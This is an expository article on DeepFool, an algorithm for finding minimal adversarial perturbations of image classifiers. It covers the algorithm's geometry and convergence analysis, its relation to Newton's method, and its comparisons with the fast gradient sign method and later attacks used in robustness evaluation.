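# DeepFool and Attacks That Cross a Linearized Decision Boundary

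## Measuring how far an image is from misclassification

DeepFool is an algorithm that estimates the smallest change to an image that will make a neural network label it differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed it in *DeepFool* as a measuring tool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers with excellent test scores give wrong answers after changes to the pixels that people can hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Their finding left open how large such a change has to be, and whether some networks tolerate more than others. DeepFool estimates the size by replacing the network near the image with a linear function, for which the smallest change follows from elementary geometry. It then makes that change and repeats the process. How well this works depends on how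 flat the network is around its inputs, which is why research on the algorithm led to research on curvature.

### The classifier and its boundary

An image with n pixel values is a point x in n-dimensional space. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, has n = 784, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, has n = 3,072. A classifier maps x to c numbers f₁(x), …, f_c(x), called logits, one for each class. The predicted label k̂(x) is the class with the highest logit. Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the label.

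The classifier thus divides the input space into regions, each with a single label. The decision boundary is the set of points between regions, where two classes tie for the highest logit. For an image x, the DeepFool paper defines

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x),

where r is the change to the pixels and ‖r‖₂ its ordinary Euclidean length. A change r that attains this minimum is a minimal perturbation.

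Δ(x) is also the distance from x to the boundary. The logits vary continuously, so any straight line from x to a point with another label must cross the boundary, and the shortest such line ends there. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) note that x + r therefore lies on the boundary and that r meets the boundary at a right angle. If r met a smooth boundary at any other angle, another point on the boundary would be closer to x. The two classes tie on the boundary, so an algorithm must go slightly past it to change the label.

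The distance to the boundary depends strongly on direction. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, reaching a test error of 1.64%, and computed perturbations that reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. The root-mean-square change was 0.058 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

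### Norms, gradients and Hessians

Euclidean length is one of several ways to measure a perturbation, such as the change r = (0.3, −0.4, 0) to a three-pixel image.

- The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

Spreading the same ℓ2 length of 0.5 evenly over the three pixels changes each one by about 0.29. The ℓ∞ norm falls to 0.29 and the ℓ1 norm rises to 0.87. A limit on ℓ∞ therefore favours faint changes everywhere, and a limit on ℓ1 favours changes to few pixels. Some authors also use ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, which is 2 in the earlier example.

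The gradient ∇g(x) of a function g is the list of its slopes at x, one per pixel. Linearization approximates g(x + r) by g(x) + ∇g(x)·r for small r. If g is the gap between two logits and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), the linearization predicts that the change above will move the gap by 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1. The Hessian H is the table of g's second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes with x. The leading term that linearization omits is ½ rᵀHr.

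High dimension makes even a linear function sensitive to small changes in its input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear score w·x whose n weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change to the image stays at ε. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, whereas early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. DeepFool exploits the same near-linearity.

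### Smallest change or fixed budget

Attacks, the algorithms that search for adversarial examples, come in two families. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and so estimates Δ(x). A fixed-budget attack starts from a size ε and looks for the most damaging change with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, usually by maximizing the loss that training minimizes. It either succeeds or fails on each image, and the share of images still classified correctly is the model's robust accuracy at ε.

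Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review co-written by two of DeepFool's inventors, say the choice of measure depends on its purpose. A budget describes the strength of an imagined attacker, so it suits security work. The average distance to the boundary is a property of the classifier alone.

A correctly classified image withstands every change of size ε exactly when Δ(x) > ε, so a list of minimal distances gives the robust accuracy at every ε, as a curve that falls as ε grows. A fixed-budget evaluation gives only one point on that curve. The curves of two models can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the ℓ2 budget in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A fixed-budget attack can also be used to estimate the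 minimal distance, by repeating it at smaller and smaller ε until it fails. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this with a strong fixed-budget attack in *AttackBench*, and it performed as well as the best minimum-norm attack in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

### What existed in 2015

Szegedy and colleagues had written down the minimum-norm problem with a chosen target label l: minimize ‖r‖₂ such that the classifier assigns l to x + r and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. (Δ(x) accepts any wrong label and, in the DeepFool paper, leaves out the pixel limits.) The condition on the label is awkward for an optimizer because labels jump. They therefore moved it into the objective and minimized

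c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine. The loss term pulls the image towards label l, the first term keeps the change small, and the constant c sets the exchange rate. Nobody knows the right c in advance, so the method solves the whole problem again for many values. The 2013 paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works, which is hard to square with the formula, since a larger c penalizes size more heavily. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it as a search for the c that yields the adversarial example at minimum distance, and that must be what was meant. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, that is, shaped like a single bowl. For neural networks it is an approximation.

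The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues gave up on minimality in exchange for speed. It linearizes the loss J and asks which change of ℓ∞ size at most ε raises the linearized loss most. Each pixel contributes its slope times its change, so every pixel should move by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

r = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation to perturb an image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

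Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the optimization of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method on a 2015 laptop. On a CIFAR-10 network of the Network in Network design, the optimization took more than 50 seconds per image and found perturbations averaging 2.4% of the image's ℓ2 length. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%. On an MNIST network, its perturbations were on average as long as the image, while those from the optimization were a quarter of that length. The comparison slightly disadvantages the fast gradient sign method, which was built for ℓ∞ and spreads its change over all pixels, making the perturbation larger in ℓ2. It also had to use one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so it changed images close to the boundary far more than necessary.

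The fast method overstates distances by different factors for different networks, which can distort comparisons between them. In the same two-way comparison, its figures are about 3.3 to 5 times the slow method's. Its figures for the two CIFAR-10 networks are nearly equal, at 12% and 13%, while the slow method's are 2.4% and 3.9%. The slow method has no entries for the two ImageNet networks in the comparison (ImageNet is a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes), and the DeepFool paper describes it as too time-consuming for large datasets.

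This was the gap that DeepFool was meant to fill: estimates at least as small as those of the slow method, at a cost that would allow whole test sets of large images. The quantity its inventors wanted to report for each network was the average relative robustness

ρ_adv = average over images of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂.

Dividing by the image's length makes the result the same whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A value of 0.024 means that, on average, a change 2.4% as long as the image is enough to cause misclassification. In practice Δ(x) is unknown, so researchers use the length of the perturbation that an attack finds instead.

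### How researchers compare attacks

A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes an image's classification, but a smaller one may exist. The distance it reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis and colleagues state formally. Among attacks that succeed on the same images, the one with the shorter perturbations gives the better estimate.

Comparisons of these attacks often use three measures. The fooling rate is the share of images for which the attack finds a perturbation that changes the label. The median norm is the perturbation size that is enough to change the label for half of the images. The number of gradient computations measures how much computation an attack needs, regardless of the hardware. Some authors count forward passes (evaluations of the network) and backward passes (computations of gradients) separately.

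None of these measures how far an attack is from the best possible result. Cinà and colleagues therefore ran 102 attack implementations, kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image, and scored every attack against this composite, with 100% for a perfect match. On five CIFAR-10 models, four of them with defences, a common implementation of DeepFool in ℓ2 fooled the models on 98.6% of images but scored 40.6%. DDN, a later minimum-norm attack, scored 92.9%. DeepFool used about 255 backward passes per image and DDN about 1,000. The results also depend on the implementation. Another software library's version of DeepFool used 1,341 backward passes, fooled the models on 84.9% of images and scored 32.3%.

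### Training against attacks, and being misled by them

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples that are recomputed as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical by generating the examples with their fast gradient method, and they gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its perturbed copy. The error rate of their MNIST network on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training against stronger attacks takes more computation, as much as fifty times that of standard training according to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

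A low error rate against one attack can also come from gradient masking. Nearly all these attacks follow gradients, so if a model's gradients vanish or point in an unhelpful direction, the attack fails or returns a very long perturbation even though a short one exists. Since reported distances are upper bounds, they are not enough on their own to distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

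The usual precaution is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of projected gradient descent (repeated small gradient steps, each followed by a projection back into the budget), the DeepFool descendant FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein observed that some of the attacks failed badly on some models, but at least one always worked well. They also observed that attacks with similar overall success often succeed on different images. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack at a single ε per norm, the practice Scionis and colleagues object to.

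### Two kinds of curvature

Much of the later work on DeepFool's linear approximation concerns curvature, and the word has two meanings in it. Boundary curvature describes the shape of the surface in input space where the label changes: a plane has none, a small sphere has a lot. Loss curvature describes how quickly the slope of the training loss changes as the input moves, and the Hessian of the loss measures it. (Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so that strictly speaking all their bending sits in the creases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that on a slightly coarser scale one can treat them as smooth.)

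The loss can be curved even when the decision boundary is flat. A linear classifier with two classes has a perfectly flat boundary, but its usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the correct class, and this function is curved, most of all at the boundary. Multiplying all the logits of any classifier by ten changes the loss Hessian but leaves every label, the boundary and every Δ(x) the same. The loss becomes nearly flat around images that the classifier already gets right with some margin, and its second derivatives near the boundary become much larger.

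In trained networks, the curvature of the loss and the curvature of the decision boundary seem to be related, and papers often use one to draw conclusions about the other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state that adversarially trained networks have flatter decision boundaries and illustrate this with the Hessian of the loss. They also note that how easy an image is to fool depends on its distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. A plane and a tightly curved surface whose nearest points are both 0.1 from an image give it the same Δ(x).

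## DeepFool with two classes

DeepFool is simplest with two classes, because a single function then determines the label. Let f(x) = f₁(x) − f₂(x) be the difference between the two logits. The classifier predicts class 1 where f is positive and class 2 where f is negative, and the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a linear f, for which the minimal perturbation has an exact formula.

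### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a constant. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the n-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. The vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane, since any two boundary points x and x′ satisfy w·(x − x′) = 0.

A perturbation r reaches the boundary if w·(x + r) + b = 0, that is, if w·r = −f(x). Suppose r runs along w, so that r = tw for some number t. Then w·r = t‖w‖², which gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖² and

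r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

This perturbation has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. Every other perturbation that reaches the boundary has the form r + v, where w·v = 0. Since v is perpendicular to r, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖r + v‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖v‖², so r is the shortest. The point x + r is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary.

For example, take w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (4, 2). Then f(x) = 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so r = −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. The new point is (2.8, 0.4), where f = 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies f(x) by ten but leaves r unchanged.

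### Repeating the projection

For any other differentiable f, DeepFool linearizes at the current point xᵢ. The approximation f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r is a linear function of r in which the gradient takes the place of w. The algorithm starts at the image x₀ and repeats three operations:

1. Compute f(xᵢ) and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ).
2. Take the step rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², which leads to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.
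3. Stop if f(xᵢ₊₁) and f(x₀) have opposite signs. Otherwise continue from xᵢ₊₁.

DeepFool returns the sum of all the steps, which is the displacement from the original image to the last point. For an image with two pixels, the graph of f is a surface over a plane. The linearization is the surface's tangent plane at xᵢ, which crosses height zero along a straight line, and the step goes to the nearest point on that line. Each round needs one gradient, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough on image networks.

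A simple example has two pixels (x, y) and the function f(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4. Its boundary is an ellipse centred on the origin, 4 units wide and 2 high, and f is positive outside it. The gradient is (2x, 8y). At the starting point (2, 1), f = 4 and the gradient is (4, 8), whose squared length is 80. The first step is −(4/80)(4, 8) = (−0.2, −0.4), which leads to (1.8, 0.6).

| Steps taken | Point | f | Gradient | Length of next step |
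|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | (4, 8) | 0.4472 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | (3.6, 4.8) | 0.1133 |
| 2 | (1.7320, 0.5093) | 0.0375 | (3.464, 4.075) | 0.0070 |
| 3 | (1.7275, 0.5040) | 0.00013 | (3.455, 4.032) | 0.00003 |

The points converge to about (1.727, 0.504), at a distance of 0.566 from the start.

None of these points is inside the ellipse. For this function, the error of the linearization after a step (a, b) is exactly a² + 4b², which is positive, so f stays above zero after every step. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm would therefore never stop. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that in practice DeepFool often converges to a point on the boundary in this way, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to move the point across the boundary.

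### Newton's method with many unknowns

With a single pixel, DeepFool's step is −f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With n pixels there is still only one equation, so the problem is underdetermined and its solutions usually form a surface. The solutions of the linearized equation form a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the point on it closest to the current point.

This method is much older than DeepFool. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, trace the explicit formula for systems of equations to a 1966 paper by Adi Ben-Israel. Their version for one equation and Euclidean length is exactly DeepFool's step. Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, call the method the normal flow algorithm and point out that each step is perpendicular to the level set through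 the current point, the set where the function keeps its current value. For several equations, each step requires solving a linear system, but for one equation the gradient is enough. Levin and Ben-Israel (2001), in *Directional Newton methods in n variables*, proved that convergence is equally fast for directions close to the gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted the connection and referred readers to Walker and Watson for the convergence analysis. They also described the two-class algorithm as gradient descent with an automatic step size. If f is positive, DeepFool moves against the gradient, and it computes the multiplier f/‖∇f‖² from the current value and slope, so the step size needs no tuning.

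However, Newton's method was designed to find a solution, not to measure a distance as DeepFool is meant to. Walker and Watson had in mind tasks such as finding a point on a constraint surface, where any point will do, so their convergence theorem doesn't specify which solution the iteration will reach.

### Why the steps shrink so fast

The convergence argument needs two assumptions about f within a ball of radius ρ around the image. The gradient must be β-Lipschitz, which means it changes by at most β per unit of distance, so that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖. The gradient's norm must also be at least some positive number ζ.

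The first assumption limits the error of the linearization. A fraction t of the way along a step r, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most βt‖r‖. Integrating this difference over the whole step gives

|f(x + r) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·r| ≤ (β/2)‖r‖².

Let s(n) be the length of the n-th step, which ends at xₙ. DeepFool chooses the step so that the linearization is zero at xₙ, which leaves only the error: |f(xₙ)| ≤ (β/2)s(n)². The next step has length |f(xₙ)|/‖∇f(xₙ)‖, and the denominator is at least ζ. Therefore

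s(n+1) ≤ (β/2ζ) s(n)².

Let a = βs(1)/(2ζ). Multiplying the inequality by β/(2ζ) shows that the successive values of βs(n)/(2ζ) are at most a, a², a⁴, a⁸ and so on. If a = 0.5, these bounds are 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.004. This is quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

If a < 1, the combined length of all steps is at most

s(1) × (1 + a + a³ + a⁷ + …).

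If this total is at most ρ, the points stay in the ball and the assumptions hold at every step. The points then converge to a limit, and f is zero there because |f(xₙ)| ≤ (β/2)s(n)² and the step lengths tend to zero.

Polyak and Tremba prove this result for systems of equations. In the notation used here, their condition is β|f(x₀)|/(2ζ²) < 1, and they also require the ball to be large enough. The inequality is slightly stricter than a < 1, since s(1) can't exceed |f(x₀)|/ζ. Walker and Watson had proved a local version that also covers less smooth functions, with slower convergence. They remarked that such a result had apparently circulated as folklore without anyone publishing it.

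The ellipse satisfies the conditions. Its gradient (2x, 8y) changes fastest in the y direction, so β = 8. Within 0.64 of (2, 1), the gradient's norm is at least 4.77. This gives a ≈ 0.375 and a combined step length of at most 0.639, just under the ball's radius. The inequality limits the second step to 0.168, and its actual length is 0.113. Given that length, the inequality limits the third step to 0.011, and its actual length is 0.007.

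For a piecewise linear network, no finite β exists because the gradient jumps where two pieces meet. The argument therefore applies only to a smoothed version of the network. Within a single piece the linearization is exact, so a step that ends in the piece where it started lands on the decision boundary.

### A published condition that needs correcting

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues state a convergence result of this kind as Proposition 1 of their SuperDeepFool paper. They assume that a ball of radius ε around the image contains a boundary point and that the gradient's norm is at least ζ throughout the ball. The printed condition for convergence is ε < (ζ/β)². In the proof, they correctly derive the inequality for s(n+1) but then rely on a different condition, βε/ζ² < 1.

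Neither condition has the right units. The ratio ζ/β is the distance one must travel before a gradient of norm ζ could shrink to zero, so a limit on the radius ε should be proportional to ζ/β. The printed condition can hold when pixels run from 0 to 255 and fail when the same pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The condition in the proof depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale affects neither the boundary nor DeepFool's steps.

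A function of one pixel shows that convergence can fail even when both conditions hold. Let f(0) = 4,950, and let the slope be −10 for x ≤ 0. To the right of 0, the slope steepens by 1 per unit of distance until it reaches −100 at x = 90, where f is zero. It then flattens at the same rate until it reaches zero at x = 190, and f is constant at −5,000 from there on. Here β = 1, and the slope has magnitude at least ζ = 10 in a ball of radius 95 around the starting point 0. Both conditions require ε < 100, so both hold. But the first step has length 4,950/10 = 495 and ends on the flat part, where the gradient is zero and the formula gives no next step. DeepFool would stop there because the sign of f has changed, and it would report a distance of 495 when the boundary is 90 away.

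A correct version needs a smaller ε and a larger ball. Suppose that a boundary point lies within ε of the image, that ε ≤ ζ/(2β), and that both assumptions on the gradient hold within 2ε of the image. The bound on the linearization error then gives s(1) ≤ 1.25ε, so a ≤ 0.3125 and the total length of the steps is at most 1.68ε. The points stay in the larger ball and converge to the boundary.

Polyak and Tremba also describe a safeguard against overlong steps. When |f| exceeds ζ²/β, they shorten the step by multiplying it by ζ²/(β|f|). If the assumptions hold in the whole space, this version converges from any starting point. DeepFool always takes the full step. That can make its estimate worse, but a step that goes too far often still changes the label, which is enough for an attack.

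### Why the limit need not be the nearest point

DeepFool's limit on the ellipse is 0.566 from the starting point, but the boundary comes closer than that. Since the minimal perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, the nearest point (x, y) must satisfy (2 − x, 1 − y) = t(x, 4y) for some number t, since (x, 4y) is half the gradient. This gives x = 2/(1 + t) and y = 1/(1 + 4t). Inserting these into the equation of the ellipse gives

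1/(1 + t)² + 1/(1 + 4t)² = 1,

which has the solution t ≈ 0.2012. The nearest point is therefore (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558. DeepFool's distance is about 1.5% too long.

The difference arises because each step is the shortest from the current point to the current linearized boundary, regardless of where the original image was. The first step follows the gradient at (2, 1), along a line at 63 degrees to the horizontal axis. The second and third follow lines at 53 and 50 degrees, as the gradient turns. But these later steps are added to the first, which is by far the longest, and they don't undo its sideways part. The total perturbation is at 61 degrees, while the perpendicular to the boundary at its endpoint is at 49 degrees. The algorithm stays there because the formula gives no further step when f is zero, whatever the angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that their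 convergence result likewise does not imply that the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. SuperDeepFool adds a step to correct the direction.

A 12-degree error in direction adds little to the path's length. If the boundary were a straight line, a path 12 degrees off the perpendicular would be 1/cos 12° ≈ 1.02 times as long as the shortest one. The ellipse curves away from the starting point, which reduces the excess from 2% to 1.5%.

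The same two assumptions also limit the error in the reported distance. Let d be the true distance to the boundary. The limit on the linearization error gives s(1) ≤ d(1 + βd/2ζ), and the later steps add a fraction of roughly βd/2ζ when βd/2ζ is small. The reported distance is therefore too long by at most about βd/ζ, as a fraction of d. This fraction is the most that the gradient can change on the way to the boundary, divided by the gradient's size. DeepFool is thus nearly exact on a nearly linear function, even though it never compares its result with other points on the boundary.

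Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their algorithm greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation, though they believed the small perturbations it found were good approximations. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, describes DeepFool's goal as quickly providing a perturbation "of average quality". The general problem was still open in numerical mathematics when Polyak and Tremba wrote. They say their own method may not find the solution closest to the start, and they list an algorithm that would as a subject for future research.

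Without a lower limit on the gradient, the error can be much larger. For example, if the image is a single pixel at x = 0 and f(x) = (x + 1)(3 − x)e^(−x), the boundary consists of the points −1 and 3, so the true distance is 1. At x = 0, f is 3 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool's first step goes to x = 3. Since f is exactly zero there, DeepFool stops, and the distance it finds is three times the true one. The function peaks at about −0.24, between the image and the nearer boundary point, so f decreases to the right at x = 0 and DeepFool moves away from the nearer point.

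## DeepFool with many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, an image can cross into any of several other regions, and DeepFool has to find the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again start with a linear classifier, for which they can compute it exactly.

### The nearest face of a polyhedron

Suppose every logit is linear, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, and the image x has label a. The label stays a as long as f_a ≥ f_k for every other class k. Each inequality holds on one side of the hyperplane where f_k = f_a. The region with label a is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, a convex polyhedron whose faces lie on these hyperplanes.

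The difference f_k − f_a is itself a linear function, with weights w_k − w_a. The two-class formula therefore gives the distance from x to the hyperplane for class k:

d_k = |f_k(x) − f_a(x)| / ‖w_k − w_a‖.

The distance to the decision boundary is the smallest d_k. No shorter perturbation can change the label, because it wouldn't reach any of the hyperplanes. The projection of x onto the nearest hyperplane does lie on the region's boundary, since a straight path that left the region earlier would have met another hyperplane at a shorter distance. If l is the class with the smallest d_k, the minimal perturbation is

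r = |f_l(x) − f_a(x)| (w_l − w_a) / ‖w_l − w_a‖².

The nearest class need not be the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a classifier for images with two pixels (x, y) could have three classes with the logits f_A = 0, f_B = x − 2 and f_C = 3y − 3. At (0, 0) the label is A and the runner-up is B. The softmax function gives A a probability of 84%, B 11% and C 4%. The logits of A and B differ by 2 and the norm of their gradient difference is 1, so B is at a distance of 2/1 = 2. The logits of A and C differ by 3 and the norm is 3, so C is at a distance of 3/3 = 1. The least probable class is the nearest because its logit rises three times as fast as B's.

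### The full algorithm

A nonlinear network's regions are not polyhedra, but the linearized logits at the current point define a polyhedron that approximates the region around it. DeepFool moves to the nearest face of this polyhedron and then linearizes again. Starting from an image x₀ with label a, it repeats four operations:

1. For every class k other than a, compute the gap f′_k = f_k(xᵢ) − f_a(xᵢ) and the gradient difference w′_k = ∇f_k(xᵢ) − ∇f_a(xᵢ).
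2. Find the class l for which |f′_k|/‖w′_k‖ is smallest.
3. Take the step rᵢ = |f′_l| w′_l / ‖w′_l‖².
4. Stop if the label is no longer a. Otherwise continue from the new point.

The class l can change from one step to the next, and the search ends once the predicted label is no longer a, even if the new label isn't l.

The convergence argument for two classes still works with this switching if its two assumptions hold for every difference f_k − f_a, with the same constants β and ζ. After a step towards class l, the linearization error limits the remaining gap to l, so another step towards l would be at most (β/2ζ)s(n)² long. DeepFool takes the shortest available step, so its next step is no longer than that. Similarly, the first step is no longer than the step towards the truly nearest class, so the reported distance again exceeds the true distance d by a fraction of at most about βd/ζ.

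### The cost of comparing classes

Each step requires the gradient of every logit, and each gradient takes one backward pass through the network. A network with ten classes needs ten backward passes per step, and an ImageNet network needs a thousand.

The code that accompanies the DeepFool paper therefore considers only some of the classes. In the copy hosted by the GitHub account CausalLearning, the Python version ranks the logits once, at the original image, and by default keeps the top ten, which are the current label and nine candidates. This reduces the computation per step by a factor of a hundred on ImageNet, and it still includes every class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten each. Two widely used attack libraries, Foolbox and CleverHans, also default to ten. According to the Foolbox documentation, a small number is usually sufficient and much faster. CleverHans ranks the classes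 again at every step, so a class whose logit rises during the search can still become a candidate.

The restriction can make the estimate worse. In the example with three classes, keeping only the top two would leave B as the only rival, and DeepFool would return a distance of 2 instead of 1. The result would still be an upper bound, since the perturbation changes the label.

### Steps for other norms

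The same approach works for any ℓp norm, ‖r‖_p = (Σ|r_j|^p)^(1/p), where the sum runs over the pixels j. To reach the linearized boundary with class k, a step r has to close the gap, so w′_k·r = |f′_k|. Hölder's inequality limits how much a step of a given size can achieve:

w′_k·r ≤ ‖w′_k‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Every step that reaches this boundary therefore has ‖r‖_p ≥ |f′_k|/‖w′_k‖_q. DeepFool chooses the class l for which this lower limit is smallest. The two sides of Hölder's inequality are equal when each |r_j| is proportional to |w′_j|^(q−1) and has the sign of w′_j, where w′_j is the entry of w′_l for pixel j. Scaling such a step so that it closes the gap gives

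r_j = |f′_l| · |w′_j|^(q−1) · sign(w′_j) / ‖w′_l‖_q^q.

For p = 2, q is also 2, and this is the step from the previous algorithm. For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1, and the class and the step become

l = the class with the smallest |f′_k|/‖w′_k‖₁,

r = |f′_l| sign(w′_l) / ‖w′_l‖₁.

Every pixel then changes by the same amount. In the ℓ1 norm, q is infinite, and the best step changes only the pixel with the steepest slope. With a gap of 10 and a gradient difference of (3, 4), the three steps are:

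| Norm to minimize | Step | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| ℓ∞ | (1.43, 1.43) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

The nearest class can also depend on the norm. Suppose class B has a gap of 5 and a gradient difference of (5, 0), while class C has a gap of 4.8 and a gradient difference of (3, 3). In ℓ2, B is at a distance of 1 and C at 1.13. In ℓ∞, B is still at 1 but C is at 0.8.

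The ℓ∞ step resembles the fast gradient sign method, which also changes every pixel by the same amount. With the usual training loss, −log of the probability of label a, the gradient of the loss is the sum of p_k(∇f_k − ∇f_a) over the other classes, where p_k is the probability of class k. With two classes, this points the same way as DeepFool's gradient difference, so DeepFool's first step differs from the fast gradient sign method only in size, which DeepFool computes from the gap and the user of the fast gradient sign method has to choose. With more classes, the loss gradient is a mixture weighted by probability, so a class with a nearby decision boundary can have little effect on it if the class is improbable.

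### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the optimization method of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, using two networks for each of three datasets. For MNIST they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network (LeNet), and for CIFAR-10 a slightly deeper LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN). For ImageNet they used the existing networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The paper reports results for these six classifiers, although its conclusion mentions eight. The table gives the average relative robustness ρ_adv as estimated by each method, with the time per image in brackets.

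| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
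| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop's processor.

DeepFool found perturbations 4% to 23% smaller than the optimization method's on all four networks where both ran, and it was at least 30 times as fast. The fast gradient sign method was four to ten times as fast as DeepFool, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as long on the smaller networks, 13 times as long on CaffeNet and 25 times on GoogLeNet.

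A rough measurement of robustness can mislead, as it does for the two ImageNet networks. Measured with the fast gradient sign method, GoogLeNet appears more robust than CaffeNet, but DeepFool finds shorter perturbations for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet. Both networks are easy to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a change a thousand times smaller than the image is enough, though their averages correspond to about 1/370 of the image's length for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

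A second comparison used the ℓ∞ norm, for which the fast gradient sign method was designed. The figures are the largest change to any pixel divided by the image's largest pixel value.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

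DeepFool's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.9 to 3. Part of this remaining advantage comes from the experiment's design, since the fast gradient sign method again used a single ε for all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that on some datasets no ε, however large, fooled the network on every image.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps in these experiments, but that figure may not apply to networks with defences. Cinà and colleagues counted about 255 backward passes per image, mostly on such networks, which would be about 25 steps at ten passes per step.

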